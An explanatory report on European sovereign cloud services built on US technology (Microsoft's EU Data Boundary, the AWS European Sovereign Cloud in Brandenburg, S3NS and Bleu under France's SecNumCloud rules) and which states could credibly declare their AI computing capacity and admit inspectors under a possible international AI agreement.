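# European sovereign clouds built on US technology: who controls the data centers, and who could declare and open them to inspection

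## What is a sovereign cloud, and why would an AI agreement care who controls it?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service sold as protected from the laws, orders or pressure of a foreign state. European buyers mostly have the United States in mind, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of the cloud computing they use. These companies now sell European services that are separated to varying degrees from their American operations. In some cases a European company runs the data center and the American company only licenses the software to it.

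Who controls such a site matters for privacy and continuity of service, and it could also matter for arms control. If governments agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, they would need to tell one another where the computers that could train it are, and let outsiders check. It is not obvious which government could credibly declare a data center in France that a French company runs on American software.

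### The roles inside a data center

A cloud data center is a building full of servers whose computing power customers rent over a network. Customers order it through the control plane, the software that manages identities, permissions and billing, and starts and stops machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the provider's main job as matching those orders to hardware so that expensive machines stay busy and secure. An AI data center differs from others mainly in having many accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation, such as graphics processing units, or GPUs) and fast links between them.

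Providers also use virtualization, which divides one physical machine into several simulated ones and partly hides the customer's work from the provider. An operator can therefore know exactly how many accelerators a bank rents without knowing what the bank computes on them.

One company can do everything in a data center, but often several share the work. A property firm may own the building while another company owns the chips. The operator runs the site day to day, using its own technicians or a contractor's. A licensor may supply the cloud software to an operator it does not control. The customer signs with a contracting party, which may be a sales subsidiary that has no role in running the servers. Each of these companies has its seat in a country whose government can give it orders.

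Such mixtures are normal outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries. In 537 of them, a foreign company or government took part as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier.

### Host state and home state

Suppose a company incorporated in Seattle owns and runs a data center near Frankfurt. Germany is the host state, the state where the data center stands. Its police can enter the building with a warrant, and its regulators can demand records from the people who work there. The United States is the home state, the state where the company is incorporated. An American court can order the managers in Seattle to hand over data the company controls, and under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, the order applies even to data stored in Germany. But American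 officials cannot enter the building without German consent.

In international law, Germany's power rests on the territorial principle and the American power on the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues describe the operator as a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis on which a government can claim authority over a site beyond its borders. They distinguish claiming authority from having control, which depends on the government's means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states concerned.

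Their estimate of how far American claims reach is striking but rough. US companies operated only 18% of the projects in the dataset, yet those projects made up 48% of the investment value. The estimate treats investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and adds a figure from the market researcher Synergy Research Group, which put 54% of the world's capacity inside the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

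By this count, the United States could assert some jurisdiction over about three quarters of the world's computing capacity. However, the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, no operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted. Sovereign clouds are also hard to classify because the dataset has no separate role for a licensor. A French-run site using American software could be counted as inside or outside US jurisdiction, depending on whether the coder considered the American company to be "providing" the cloud.

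### Three degrees of separation

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, which depends on seeing what the machines do and having the authority to control them. European services built on US technology change each by different amounts. These services fall into three broad arrangements.

Under data residency, the American company commits to keeping the customer's data in European data centers, but it still runs the service under the same chain of command.

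With an owned subsidiary, the American company has a separate European company run the service with its own managers and staff, but keeps the shares. This is operator separation, which means that a legal entity and staff separate from the technology's developer handle daily operations, but the owner does not change. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Amazon and Microsoft each offer a sovereign cloud for the EU. Both companies still own data centers used for their European services.

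A licensed operator is a European-owned company that runs American cloud software under contract. In France, S3NS does this with Google's technology and Bleu with Microsoft's.

| | Data residency | Owned subsidiary | Licensed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service | The US company | Its separate European subsidiary | A European-owned company |
| Who controls the operator | The US company | The US parent company | European shareholders |
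| Where the cloud software comes from | The US company | The US parent company | A US licensor, under contract |
| How a US order could reach the site | Directly through the company | Through the parent company | Through the licensor's software and support |

The last row matters most in a dispute. A parent company can replace a subsidiary's directors, but a licensor has leverage only through its contract and any updates the operator cannot do without. The legal difference is large, though the practical difference may be smaller if the service cannot run for long without the licensor's help.

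### Why European buyers want them

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, puts three non-EU companies' share of the European cloud market at over 70% and EU providers' share at 15%, down from 29% in 2017. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives closely matching figures, names the three companies as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and values the market at €61 billion in 2024. European providers' revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold.

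The Commission gives two reasons for concern about this dependence. Foreign laws may require a provider to hand over data in conflict with European rights, and a decision made abroad may interrupt the service. Buyers used to ask mainly which country their data was stored in. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026), they now ask who runs the infrastructure, who holds the encryption keys and how they could leave. T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, reported that demand for its sovereign offers had more than quadrupled since mid-2025. This is the seller's own figure, but public contracts also suggest rising demand. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years.

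These buyers wanted protection from a foreign court order or a sudden loss of service, and none was thinking of an AI treaty. But the structures they are paying for also change who holds the powers needed to carry one out.

### Why AI verification starts with counting chips

An agreement to limit AI development has to cover something that outsiders can check. AI accelerators are better candidates than models or algorithms because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, whereas people can copy a model file and an engineer can memorize an algorithm. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

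Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out the simplest procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A state reports the chips it has. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Monitoring of the factories and the supply chain then detects new chips as they appear. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately, given access, whereas chips that report their own location would probably need better protection against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable now, and identifies the strongest precedent as the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounting of declared nuclear material with site visits. The drawback is that inspection takes a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot be everywhere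 all the time.

A declaration is a state's formal statement to other parties of which relevant facilities exist and what they contain. Inspectors acting for those parties or for an international body then enter the facilities to check the declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, and seven include on-site inspectors. In the scheme the paper describes, most existing capacity comes under control because states declare it when they join.

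Outsiders could perhaps find the largest sites without a declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite surveillance reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. They also report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to an owning company. It is evidently much easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is, which is a problem with a sovereign cloud because the owner and the site may be under the authority of different states.

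Proposed agreements differ in how small a site they would cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of AI training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list its monitoring threshold as 16 H100s, which two ordinary AI servers would reach. Another proposal in their comparison would require a license from 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or about a hundred H100s at their rated speed. Under either rule, a sovereign cloud with a modest AI service would have to be registered.

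Self-reporting alone would not satisfy a rival. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' reports on their own systems under existing domestic rules do not replace outside verification. Even a correct chip count does not prove that the chips are doing what their owner claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could check this without exposing the models or data, but cautions that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

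No agreement in force obliges states to declare their AI computing capacity or to admit inspectors to it. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only looser arrangements. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors studying firmer arrangements, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

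Most of this work assumes that each facility belongs to a state that can take responsibility for it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty problems out of their analysis but concede that these "may bind earlier than technical limits". That could be true of sovereign clouds.

### What would make a declaration credible

No treaty defines what makes a declaration of AI computing capacity credible, but the verification proposals and the division of power between host and home states suggest four tests. The same tests apply to an offer to let inspectors in.

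Knowledge means that the state can establish the number and type of accelerators at each site from records it has some way to check. A building permit or an electricity bill would help the state find a site but would not show how many accelerators it holds. A state can meet this test without knowing what customers run on the machines.

Authority means that the state can compel the operator to report its hardware, let inspectors in and leave the hardware in place while they count it. Voluntary cooperation is worth less because the company can withdraw it. In the Frankfurt example, Germany has more direct power over access to the data center, and the United States over the company's central records.

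A declaration is complete if no other state can show that something was left out. Baker and colleagues treat checking completeness as a separate task from checking declared uses, because a state could describe nine data centers accurately and still omit a tenth. Evidence of an omission could come from satellites, whistleblowers or the sales records of chip companies. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information on the GPUs, so American suppliers would be well placed to provide such evidence. Divided control could also leave both states' declarations incomplete without either state lying. Germany might omit the Frankfurt site because it belongs to an American company, and the United States might omit it because it is on German soil.

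Durability means no other state can undo the offer. Germany might promise ten years of inspections at a data center in Frankfurt, but the US government could then order the company to withdraw its software or stop sharing technical information with foreigners. An American promise to open the same building would be just as fragile, because Germany could refuse to let the inspectors into the country.

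## How do Amazon and Microsoft separate the European data centers they still own?

Microsoft and Amazon both still control the companies that run their European clouds, but they separate those clouds from their American operations in different ways. Microsoft kept its worldwide cloud and restricted where European data goes and who can access it. Amazon built a second cloud in Germany, with separate accounts, staff and companies.

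### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data inside the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Microsoft introduced it in stages from January 2023 and announced its completion in February 2025. It applies to Microsoft 365, the company's main business applications and most services on Azure, its cloud platform. The first stage covered customer data, meaning the files, messages and databases that customers put into these services. Microsoft later added personal data in system logs, with names replaced by codes, and the data it collects when customers ask for technical support.

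*Public Cloud Sovereignty Analysis* (2025), a comparison of the three American providers, describes the boundary as a contractual and operational commitment that is easy for customers to adopt. But it notes that some global services fall outside the boundary and that Microsoft can still allow remote access from outside the EU for operational work. An engineer near Seattle could see some of the contents of a Dublin database while repairing it, although the stored copy never leaves Ireland. Microsoft also permits data transfers for detecting attacks and transfers that a customer's users start, for instance by opening a file in Tokyo.

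Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is a form of data residency, so it does not change who owns or operates the data centers. Microsoft holds its European sites through local subsidiaries and runs them as part of one worldwide service. The boundary therefore makes almost no difference to a declaration of computing capacity.

### European approval, customer keys and private deployments

In 2025 Microsoft promised a board of European nationals to oversee its European data center operations, and announced further controls for its sovereign cloud. One of them, Data Guardian, requires a Microsoft employee living in Europe to approve remote access by any engineer outside Europe. The employee can watch the session live, and the system records it in a log that would reveal later tampering. This gives someone under European law the chance to refuse access, but Microsoft can still instruct or replace that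 employee.

With customer-held keys, data protection depends less on Microsoft's staff. The customer keeps the encryption keys in a device it controls, and Azure services can read the data only after that device unlocks it. If the customer disconnects the device, Microsoft can't read the data it holds. The protection is weaker during computation, because most programs need unencrypted data in memory. Azure's confidential computing closes part of this gap by protecting data in use. Neither method hides how many machines a customer rents.

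In a private deployment, Azure software runs on machines in the customer's own building or at a site the customer chooses. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft expanded its sovereign range on October 20, 2026, combining disconnected operation, local AI and developer tools, customer-held keys and European oversight of operators' access. An earlier description by the consultancy ironPeak left open how the customer-managed keys would work and whether only large customers could have them. Frontier Research still sees a gap between controlling operations and being independent of the supplier.

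Private deployments change control more than the other measures do. The customer holds the hardware and can run it without a connection to Microsoft, so Microsoft's role is close to a licensor's. The host state could ask the customer, perhaps a ministry or a bank on its territory, how many accelerators it has. For Microsoft's public cloud, the state would have to ask a Microsoft subsidiary.

### Amazon's companies in Germany

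Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud on January 15, 2026 in Brandenburg, the German state that surrounds Berlin (Amazon, 2026). It plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the site. According to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*, the cloud opened with 90 of the 240 services AWS offers globally, and its first customers had already been using it for about six weeks.

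Amazon does not yet own all the data centers its European Sovereign Cloud uses. According to the State of Brandenburg's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud geht in Betrieb* (2026), AWS began in rented colocation data centers, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to several tenants. AWS plans to add its own data centers gradually, including one south of Berlin and one in the south of the state. Peter's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg*, a post for the German cloud company ayedo, identifies these sites as Baruth/Mark and Finsterwalde. While Amazon rents, an inspector would probably need the landlord's cooperation to enter the building and Amazon's to reach the servers.

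Four German companies divide the work. Each is a GmbH, a private limited company. Customers sign with a fifth company, in Luxembourg.

| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH | Parent of the three other German companies |
| Amazon Data Services European Sovereign Cloud GmbH | Owns and operates the infrastructure |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud Development Centre GmbH | Employs the people who operate the services |
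| Amazon European Sovereign Cloud Trust Services GmbH | Holds the certificates that prove the cloud's identity to other computers |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL (Luxembourg) | Signs contracts with customers in the EU |

AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these roles. The infrastructure company ought to have the hardware inventory that a declaration would draw on, and the staffing company employs the people who could confirm it. Both companies are in Germany, but Luxembourg has the more direct authority over the company that signs the customer contracts.

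AWS describes the German parent, a GmbH, as "locally controlled". Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?* reports that the GmbH is not a direct subsidiary of the American parent, but that Amazon ultimately owns it and its results end up in Amazon's accounts. Abilian, a French software company that scores clouds for sovereignty, also treats Amazon.com Inc. as the parent and gives the service about half the available points for legal jurisdiction. AWS's public account of the structure does not name the company that directly holds the German parent's shares, but German authorities can find out because every GmbH has to file a list of its shareholders with the public commercial register.

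A minor link to Amazon's US operations remains in *Amazon Data Services European Sovereign Cloud GmbH*, an entry from RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe. It lists the infrastructure company's address in Potsdam and a telephone number with a northern Virginia area code. The number doesn't prove who directs the company, but it shows that the corporate separation doesn't extend to every contact detail.

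### Directors and advisers

The German parent has two managing directors, Stéphane Israël and Stefan Hoechbauer. AWS says Israël is responsible for management and operations, including infrastructure, technology and services. Hoechbauer handles governance and compliance. Both are EU citizens living in the EU and must act in the GmbH's interests.

Israël also leads AWS's wider work on digital sovereignty, and Hoechbauer is also its vice president of sales for Germany and central Europe. *Managing Director*, Amazon's job advertisement for the GmbH, appeared under the German branch of the Luxembourg company. A director thus owes a duty to the GmbH while also having a career inside the Amazon group.

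An advisory board of five meets alongside them. Three members, a majority, are Amazon employees: Stéphane Ducable from public policy, Ian McGarry from engineering and Barbara Scarafia from the legal department. The two independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former vice president of Twitter. When Amazon first presented the structure in June 2025, it planned four members and promised that at least one would be independent.

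According to AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, the board receives briefings and gives the managing directors opinions on access controls, criteria for staff and the cloud's ability to operate independently. Its members must act in the best interest of the sovereign cloud. AWS does not describe any power for them to overrule the directors or the owner, but the customer contract gives them one limited role when the owner wants to change the articles of association.

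### A separate control plane

AWS organizes its cloud into regions, which are clusters of data centers. The ordinary regions operate mostly independently but share a few systems, such as billing and account management. The Brandenburg region belongs to a separate partition, a copy of the cloud with its own billing, account and identity systems.

A customer with an ordinary AWS account therefore has to open a new one, because the old login does not work in Brandenburg. An administrator in Seattle should face the same barrier. Customers can still move their work between the clouds, and AWS's *Sovereign failover* explains how to prepare for this in case political events or new rules threaten their access to one of them. A computation running in Brandenburg could then continue in Virginia the next day if the customer has arranged it.

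AWS also separated the systems other computers use to find and recognize the cloud. Its domain name service, which translates names into network addresses, uses name servers whose names end in European suffixes rather than ones such as ".com", which an American company administers. A European certificate authority issues the digital certificates that prove a server's identity, and European companies provide the network connections.

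AWS keeps customers' content in the EU unless they decide otherwise, along with the metadata customers create, such as permissions and resource labels. But it allows operational data, including internal system metrics, to go to its global teams for capacity management, performance monitoring and security. This exception matters for an AI agreement because a declaration would be about capacity, and Amazon's American staff may learn a good deal about what is installed in Brandenburg from figures collected to manage capacity. AWS has not specified whether those figures include accelerator counts.

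The separation is also meant to let the cloud run on its own. Amazon promised in its launch announcement that the cloud could operate indefinitely if communications with the rest of the world failed. In exceptional cases, authorized staff living in the EU can use a replica of the source code to help keep it running. At the launch, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), pointed out that disconnected operation still had to be tested.

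On October 24, 2026, AWS tested running the cloud without its connection to the private network that links AWS's regions. AWS planned for the test to last several hours and later reported that it had succeeded. This is good evidence that the control plane does not need a constant connection to America, but it does not show how well the cloud would run after a year without new software or replacement chips.

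AWS plans to extend the same cloud to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal through Local Zones, smaller installations linked to the German region. Local personnel would handle daily operations, but the zones would use services in Brandenburg. One sovereign cloud would have four host states. Germany might be able to obtain central records about machines in Portugal, but only Portugal could compel access for inspectors to the site there. AWS also offers to place its equipment in customers' own data centers, which could add many small sites to a declaration.

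### Who may work there

AWS (2025) warrants, in a contract addendum that applies to every account in the sovereign cloud, that only designated staff will operate the services and control the technical systems. These staff must work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be EU residents or citizens, and be in the EU while doing this work. An American engineer who lives in Berlin would therefore qualify.

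AWS is gradually moving to a workforce of only EU citizens because, it says, operators should have lasting ties to the EU. Residents who are not citizens continue to work there during the transition. The December 2025 addendum did not promise an all-citizen workforce, so AWS's hiring policy goes further than its contract.

The staff's terms of employment require them to obey EU and national law, and AWS trains them in the protections for employees who report violations. This could also help expose an incomplete declaration. If AWS left a hall of accelerators out of its declaration, the people maintaining them would be in Germany, where German investigators could reach them, and would know how to report the omission.

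AWS's global teams still write the services, and its plans allow the European staff to consult technical specialists abroad. AWS promised to design and monitor these contacts carefully. The European operators control access to the systems but do not have to understand all the software they run.

### What the Nitro System hides

AWS builds its servers so that even an operator inside the building cannot see everything. Customers rent virtual machines, which run under a program called the hypervisor. In a conventional design, an administrator with full rights can log in to the hypervisor's management system and read the memory of any virtual machine on the server.

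The Nitro System removes that login. Dedicated cards inside the server take over storage, networking and management, and a security chip checks the built-in software when the server starts. The main processor runs only a reduced hypervisor, which nobody can log in to. To start or stop a virtual machine, an operator sends a command through a limited set of interfaces. AWS commits to logging every use of these interfaces and requiring authentication and authorization. It also promises in its service terms that none of the interfaces lets its personnel read or copy a customer's content.

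A technician can therefore replace a failed GPU server, and the billing system can charge a customer for eight GPU servers, without anyone at AWS seeing the data or the model on them. An inspector relying on the operator's tools would not see the data or the model either.

Nitro protects the basic machines that AWS rents out through its EC2 service. In Brandenburg, all EC2 capacity uses Nitro, which AWS says is a first among its regions. Several other services also give operators no technical means of access, but AWS claims this only for "many" of its core systems. In the contract, AWS promises that its personnel outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customer content, but it makes no equally general promise about staff inside the EU.

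The British security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Without this review, the claims would come only from the seller. NCC Group examined the design before the Brandenburg region opened, so its finding does not confirm that each server there matches the design or that later versions will keep the same protections.

### What the auditors tested

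Auditors have since examined the sovereign cloud itself. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* describes two reports on 69 services. One follows SOC 2, an auditing standard for service providers, and covers security, availability and confidentiality. The other follows C5, the BSI's catalogue of requirements for cloud providers. AWS also obtained seven ISO certificates.

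Both reports are Type 1, meaning the auditors judged whether AWS had designed suitable controls and put them in place by a given date. For a Type 2 report, auditors would test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

The SOC 2 auditors also compared the controls with AWS's Sovereign Reference Framework, a list of criteria on governance, operations, data residency and isolation. AWS wrote the criteria and regards each as binding on itself, so this part of the audit shows whether AWS has set up what it promised, but not whether the promises go far enough. C5 is a more independent standard because the BSI wrote it.

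Under the addendum, AWS selects and pays auditors to check its security at least once a year, including the security of its physical data centers. Customers can see the report if they sign a confidentiality agreement. None of these standards requires auditors to publish the number of accelerators at a site, so a clean report would do little to help check a declaration.

The Dutch government commissioned the law firm Greenberg Traurig to examine data sovereignty and the availability of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026) quotes the main conclusion, that American access or a suspension under sanctions was unlikely but "not inconceivable". The lawyers did not investigate AWS's technical or organizational measures.

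*Sovereign cloud* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that some critics of the American providers thought the study too lenient. The government took the study offline for a time and then republished it. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the accompanying message had needed clarification and that the report itself had not changed. The lawyers did not test the technology when they assessed the legal exposure, and it was not the job of the auditors who tested the controls to decide what an American owner could lawfully order.

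### What Amazon can still do as the owner

The owner of a GmbH, a German limited liability company, can in practice give its directors binding instructions, even on a single decision, because section 37 of the Limited Liability Companies Act requires them to respect the limits that shareholders set by resolution. In a German stock corporation, by contrast, the management board runs the business on its own responsibility.

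Shareholders also appoint the directors. Under section 38 they can normally dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, though the articles of association may restrict dismissal to serious cases. A dismissed director may still be entitled to salary but can no longer act for the company. Amazon has already changed the directors once. In June 2025 it named Kathrin Renz, an AWS vice president, as the first managing director, and by the launch in January 2026 Israël and Hoechbauer held the posts.

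Directors do not have to follow an instruction to break German or EU law, and one who did could be personally liable. If Israël refused an illegal order from Amazon, the company could try to replace him, but under its contract the successor would have to be an EU citizen living in the EU, and would face the same legal risk. A director would have much weaker grounds for refusing a lawful order, such as closing a hall of servers or moving accelerators elsewhere.

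The duty to act in the best interest of the GmbH adds only limited protection, because German courts restrain a sole owner mainly when its instructions would take capital needed to protect creditors or leave the company unable to pay its debts. Otherwise, the owner largely decides what the company's interest is.

In the addendum, AWS promises to respect additional rights that the German parent's articles give to the managing directors and the advisory board, and to give customers 12 months' notice before any material change to those articles. AWS can skip the notice if the board unanimously agrees that the change harms neither the cloud's independence nor its obligations to customers. Any member, including either of the independent ones, can therefore insist on the full period, unless the change is necessary to comply with "applicable law".

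The addendum does not limit that phrase to European law. AWS might argue that an American legal requirement allowed it to change the articles at once, and a customer could dispute this. Even without the exception, the clause only delays a change. Company law requires three quarters of the votes cast, a notary and an entry in the commercial register for a change to the articles. If one Amazon company holds all the shares, it can supply the votes alone. The register entry would at least make the change visible to German authorities.

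Enforcement would also be awkward because customers contract with the Luxembourg company, not the company whose articles would change. They could terminate the contract or claim for breach, but this would probably not reverse a change that the German register had already accepted.

For a declaration, the owner's right to information may matter more than its right to dismiss anyone. Section 51a of the same act lets a shareholder demand information about the company's affairs and inspect its books, and the articles cannot remove that right. Amazon's American managers could use whichever company holds the shares to ask how many accelerators the German companies have installed, and the directors would normally have to answer. The data commitments probably would not prevent this, because a count of Amazon's own machines is neither customer content nor customer-created metadata.

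## How do S3NS and Bleu run US technology under French ownership?

Thales, a French defense and technology group, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Capgemini, a French IT services company, and Orange, the French telecoms operator, own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. Google and Microsoft cannot replace the directors of S3NS or Bleu, whereas Amazon can replace those of its companies in Brandenburg.

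The owners designed both companies to obtain SecNumCloud, a qualification for cloud services from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Many of their target customers cannot use a cloud without it. According to *Case M.10855* (2023), the European Commission's merger decision on Bleu, French government departments must keep sensitive data on the state's own cloud or on a private one approved by ANSSI.

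### Who may own a qualified provider

In version 3.2 of its SecNumCloud rules, *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)*, dated March 8, 2022, ANSSI added requirements meant to protect a cloud service from non-EU law. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state, though not necessarily in France.

ANSSI also limits shareholders based outside the EU. Each may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and together they may hold at most 39%. An American company with 24% and a Japanese company with 15% would reach the joint limit exactly. If the Japanese company bought another 1%, the provider would no longer qualify, even though Europeans still held 60%.

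The limits also apply to indirect holdings, so an American company cannot avoid them by buying shares through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. Amazon's German companies would exceed the limits no matter how carefully Amazon separated their staff and systems.

Thales, Capgemini and Orange are publicly listed, so foreign funds can buy their shares. For listed shares, ANSSI counts only the holders that French company law requires to declare their stake, a requirement that starts at 5%. An American pension fund with 2% of Orange would therefore not count toward the limits.

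A shareholder with less than 24% could still control a company if it had special rights. ANSSI therefore bars non-EU shareholders, alone or together, from having a veto or appointing most of the board, whether by contract or under the articles of association. If a legal, organizational or technical change might affect compliance with any of these rules, the provider must tell its customers within a month.

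### What an American supplier may do

A supplier can be indispensable to a provider without owning any of its shares. ANSSI allows foreign technology, but a supplier based outside the EU, or controlled from outside it, must be technically unable to obtain the data that the service handles, so a promise not to look at it is not enough. The rule covers customers' own data and technical records with information about them, such as logs, access settings and administrators' identities.

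The supplier must also guarantee the provider "operating autonomy" or hold its own SecNumCloud qualification. ANSSI defines autonomy as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills, or with services that at least two other companies can supply. Two other companies able to maintain Google's cloud software would be hard to find, so S3NS presumably has to rely on its own staff.

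The cloud still has to receive updates and send out some information, such as billing data or the logs needed to investigate a fault. The provider must be able to check that updates are authentic and harmless, and to delete any that are not. It does this on dedicated machines that it runs itself, in a zone isolated from the rest of the infrastructure. Outgoing information passes through similar machines, where the provider can remove anything that would compromise its customers' confidentiality.

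These restrictions protect information about customers and probably don't cover a count of accelerators. Google or Microsoft could therefore estimate how much hardware its French operator has from license fees or fault reports. Amazon has a more direct source of this information in Brandenburg because its global teams receive operational data for capacity management.

### Location and staff

The provider must store and process customers' data and the technical records in the EU, and must carry out administration and monitoring from there. Customer support may come from outside the EU if the provider lists the tasks and controls them from inside the EU.

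If an engineer in California needs to see a French hospital's data to solve a problem the hospital has reported, the hospital must first give explicit consent, and the engineer must have passed background checks. The engineer then connects through a secure gateway, where a vetted person watches in real time and can block any action. The provider logs the session and withdraws the engineer's access afterward.

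ANSSI's hiring rules require background checks but not EU citizenship, a requirement AWS is moving toward in Brandenburg. The checks are stricter for administrators who could raise their own access rights, act without leaving a trace or switch off the logs. If someone who has not passed the stricter checks maintains the infrastructure remotely, they too must use a supervised gateway.

### What the qualification certifies

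ANSSI decides whether to qualify a service after outside evaluators have examined it. The evaluators work from a grid that lists every requirement and the minimum checks for each, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by LSTI, a company that carries out such evaluations. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on April 30, 2026, that there are 1,200 control points (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

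A qualification covers a named service, and the same company may sell other services without it. Qualification gives customers little technical protection from the provider itself. ANSSI states in the rules that they provide only contractual commitments against this risk, and it advises customers who want more protection to encrypt their data with keys they control.

Strubel told the inquiry that encryption does not solve the whole problem, because the cloud still needs the key while it processes the data. He considers confidential computing neither reliable nor widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. SecNumCloud therefore depends on the provider to protect data from everyone else, and ANSSI insists that this provider be European.

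ANSSI warns customers that virtualization separates them from one another less well than different physical machines would. It also warns that the qualification does not replace the extra legal requirements for health records or restricted government information.

### Who owns and runs S3NS

Thales created S3NS with Google in 2022. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes S3NS as fully controlled by Thales, while Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* calls it a joint venture with Google. Both can be true if Google is a minority shareholder. Neither announcement gives Google's stake, but it cannot exceed 24% if S3NS is to keep its qualification.

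ANSSI qualified PREMI3NS, the company's sovereign cloud, on December 17, 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) lists the provider under its legal name, Thales Cloud Sécurisé, with an address in Paris. A French authority that wanted records about the service would presumably start with this company. The qualification covers rented machines, containers (packaged applications that can run on different machines) and tools for building applications, but not finished software such as email. It lasts three years, with yearly audits.

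The decision attests that the service offers protection from non-EU law. ANSSI (2025) used the same wording for Cloud Temple, a French provider, so S3NS did not receive a lower grade of certificate for using Google's software. Thales goes further and claims "immunity" from such laws, as does Orange Business, Orange's corporate services arm, in a white paper on Bleu. A French agency's certificate cannot determine how far an American court would try to apply US law.

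S3NS has nearly 200 employees in France. About thirty customers tried the cloud before it was qualified, and those moving to it include insurers, the online bank Qonto and the holiday company Club Med. The electricity company EDF chose it for strategic data, and Thales uses it for its own engineering.

According to Thales, only S3NS employees operate and manage PREMI3NS, in data centers in France, so they hold the administrator rights that Google's staff have in Google's own cloud. Google supplies the technology and helps S3NS run it without connections to the rest of Google's systems. Thales doesn't make clear in its announcements who owns the servers, which could belong to S3NS, Thales or another company.

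French authorities should be able to find out what accelerators, if any, PREMI3NS contains, because SecNumCloud requires the provider to keep an up-to-date inventory of all the equipment behind the service, with the model, location and owner of each item. The number of accelerators may grow, since S3NS is preparing to add generative AI services.

### How S3NS screens Google's updates

Google constantly changes its cloud software, and S3NS has to decide which changes to accept. Victor Vuillard, S3NS's technical and security director, has described the process for Thales.

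1. Google releases an update, and S3NS intercepts it before it can reach the customers' cloud.
2. S3NS sends it to a quarantine environment, a second cloud that contains no customer data.
3. Automated tools open each binary, the form of a program that a computer runs, and test it against a series of security criteria.
4. S3NS runs the new version and compares its behavior with that of the previous one.
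5. If the results are satisfactory, S3NS installs the update in the cloud that customers use. Otherwise it can refuse.

S3NS also has access to Google's source code, the software as programmers write it. Checking the binaries is still useful because the source code shows what they do only if Google built them from that code.

On average, S3NS updates five million system components a year, or almost 14,000 a day. A company with 200 employees cannot read all of this, so software must do most of the screening. Comparing versions would probably expose a program that began contacting an unknown server, but would be less likely to expose hidden code that did nothing until a certain date.

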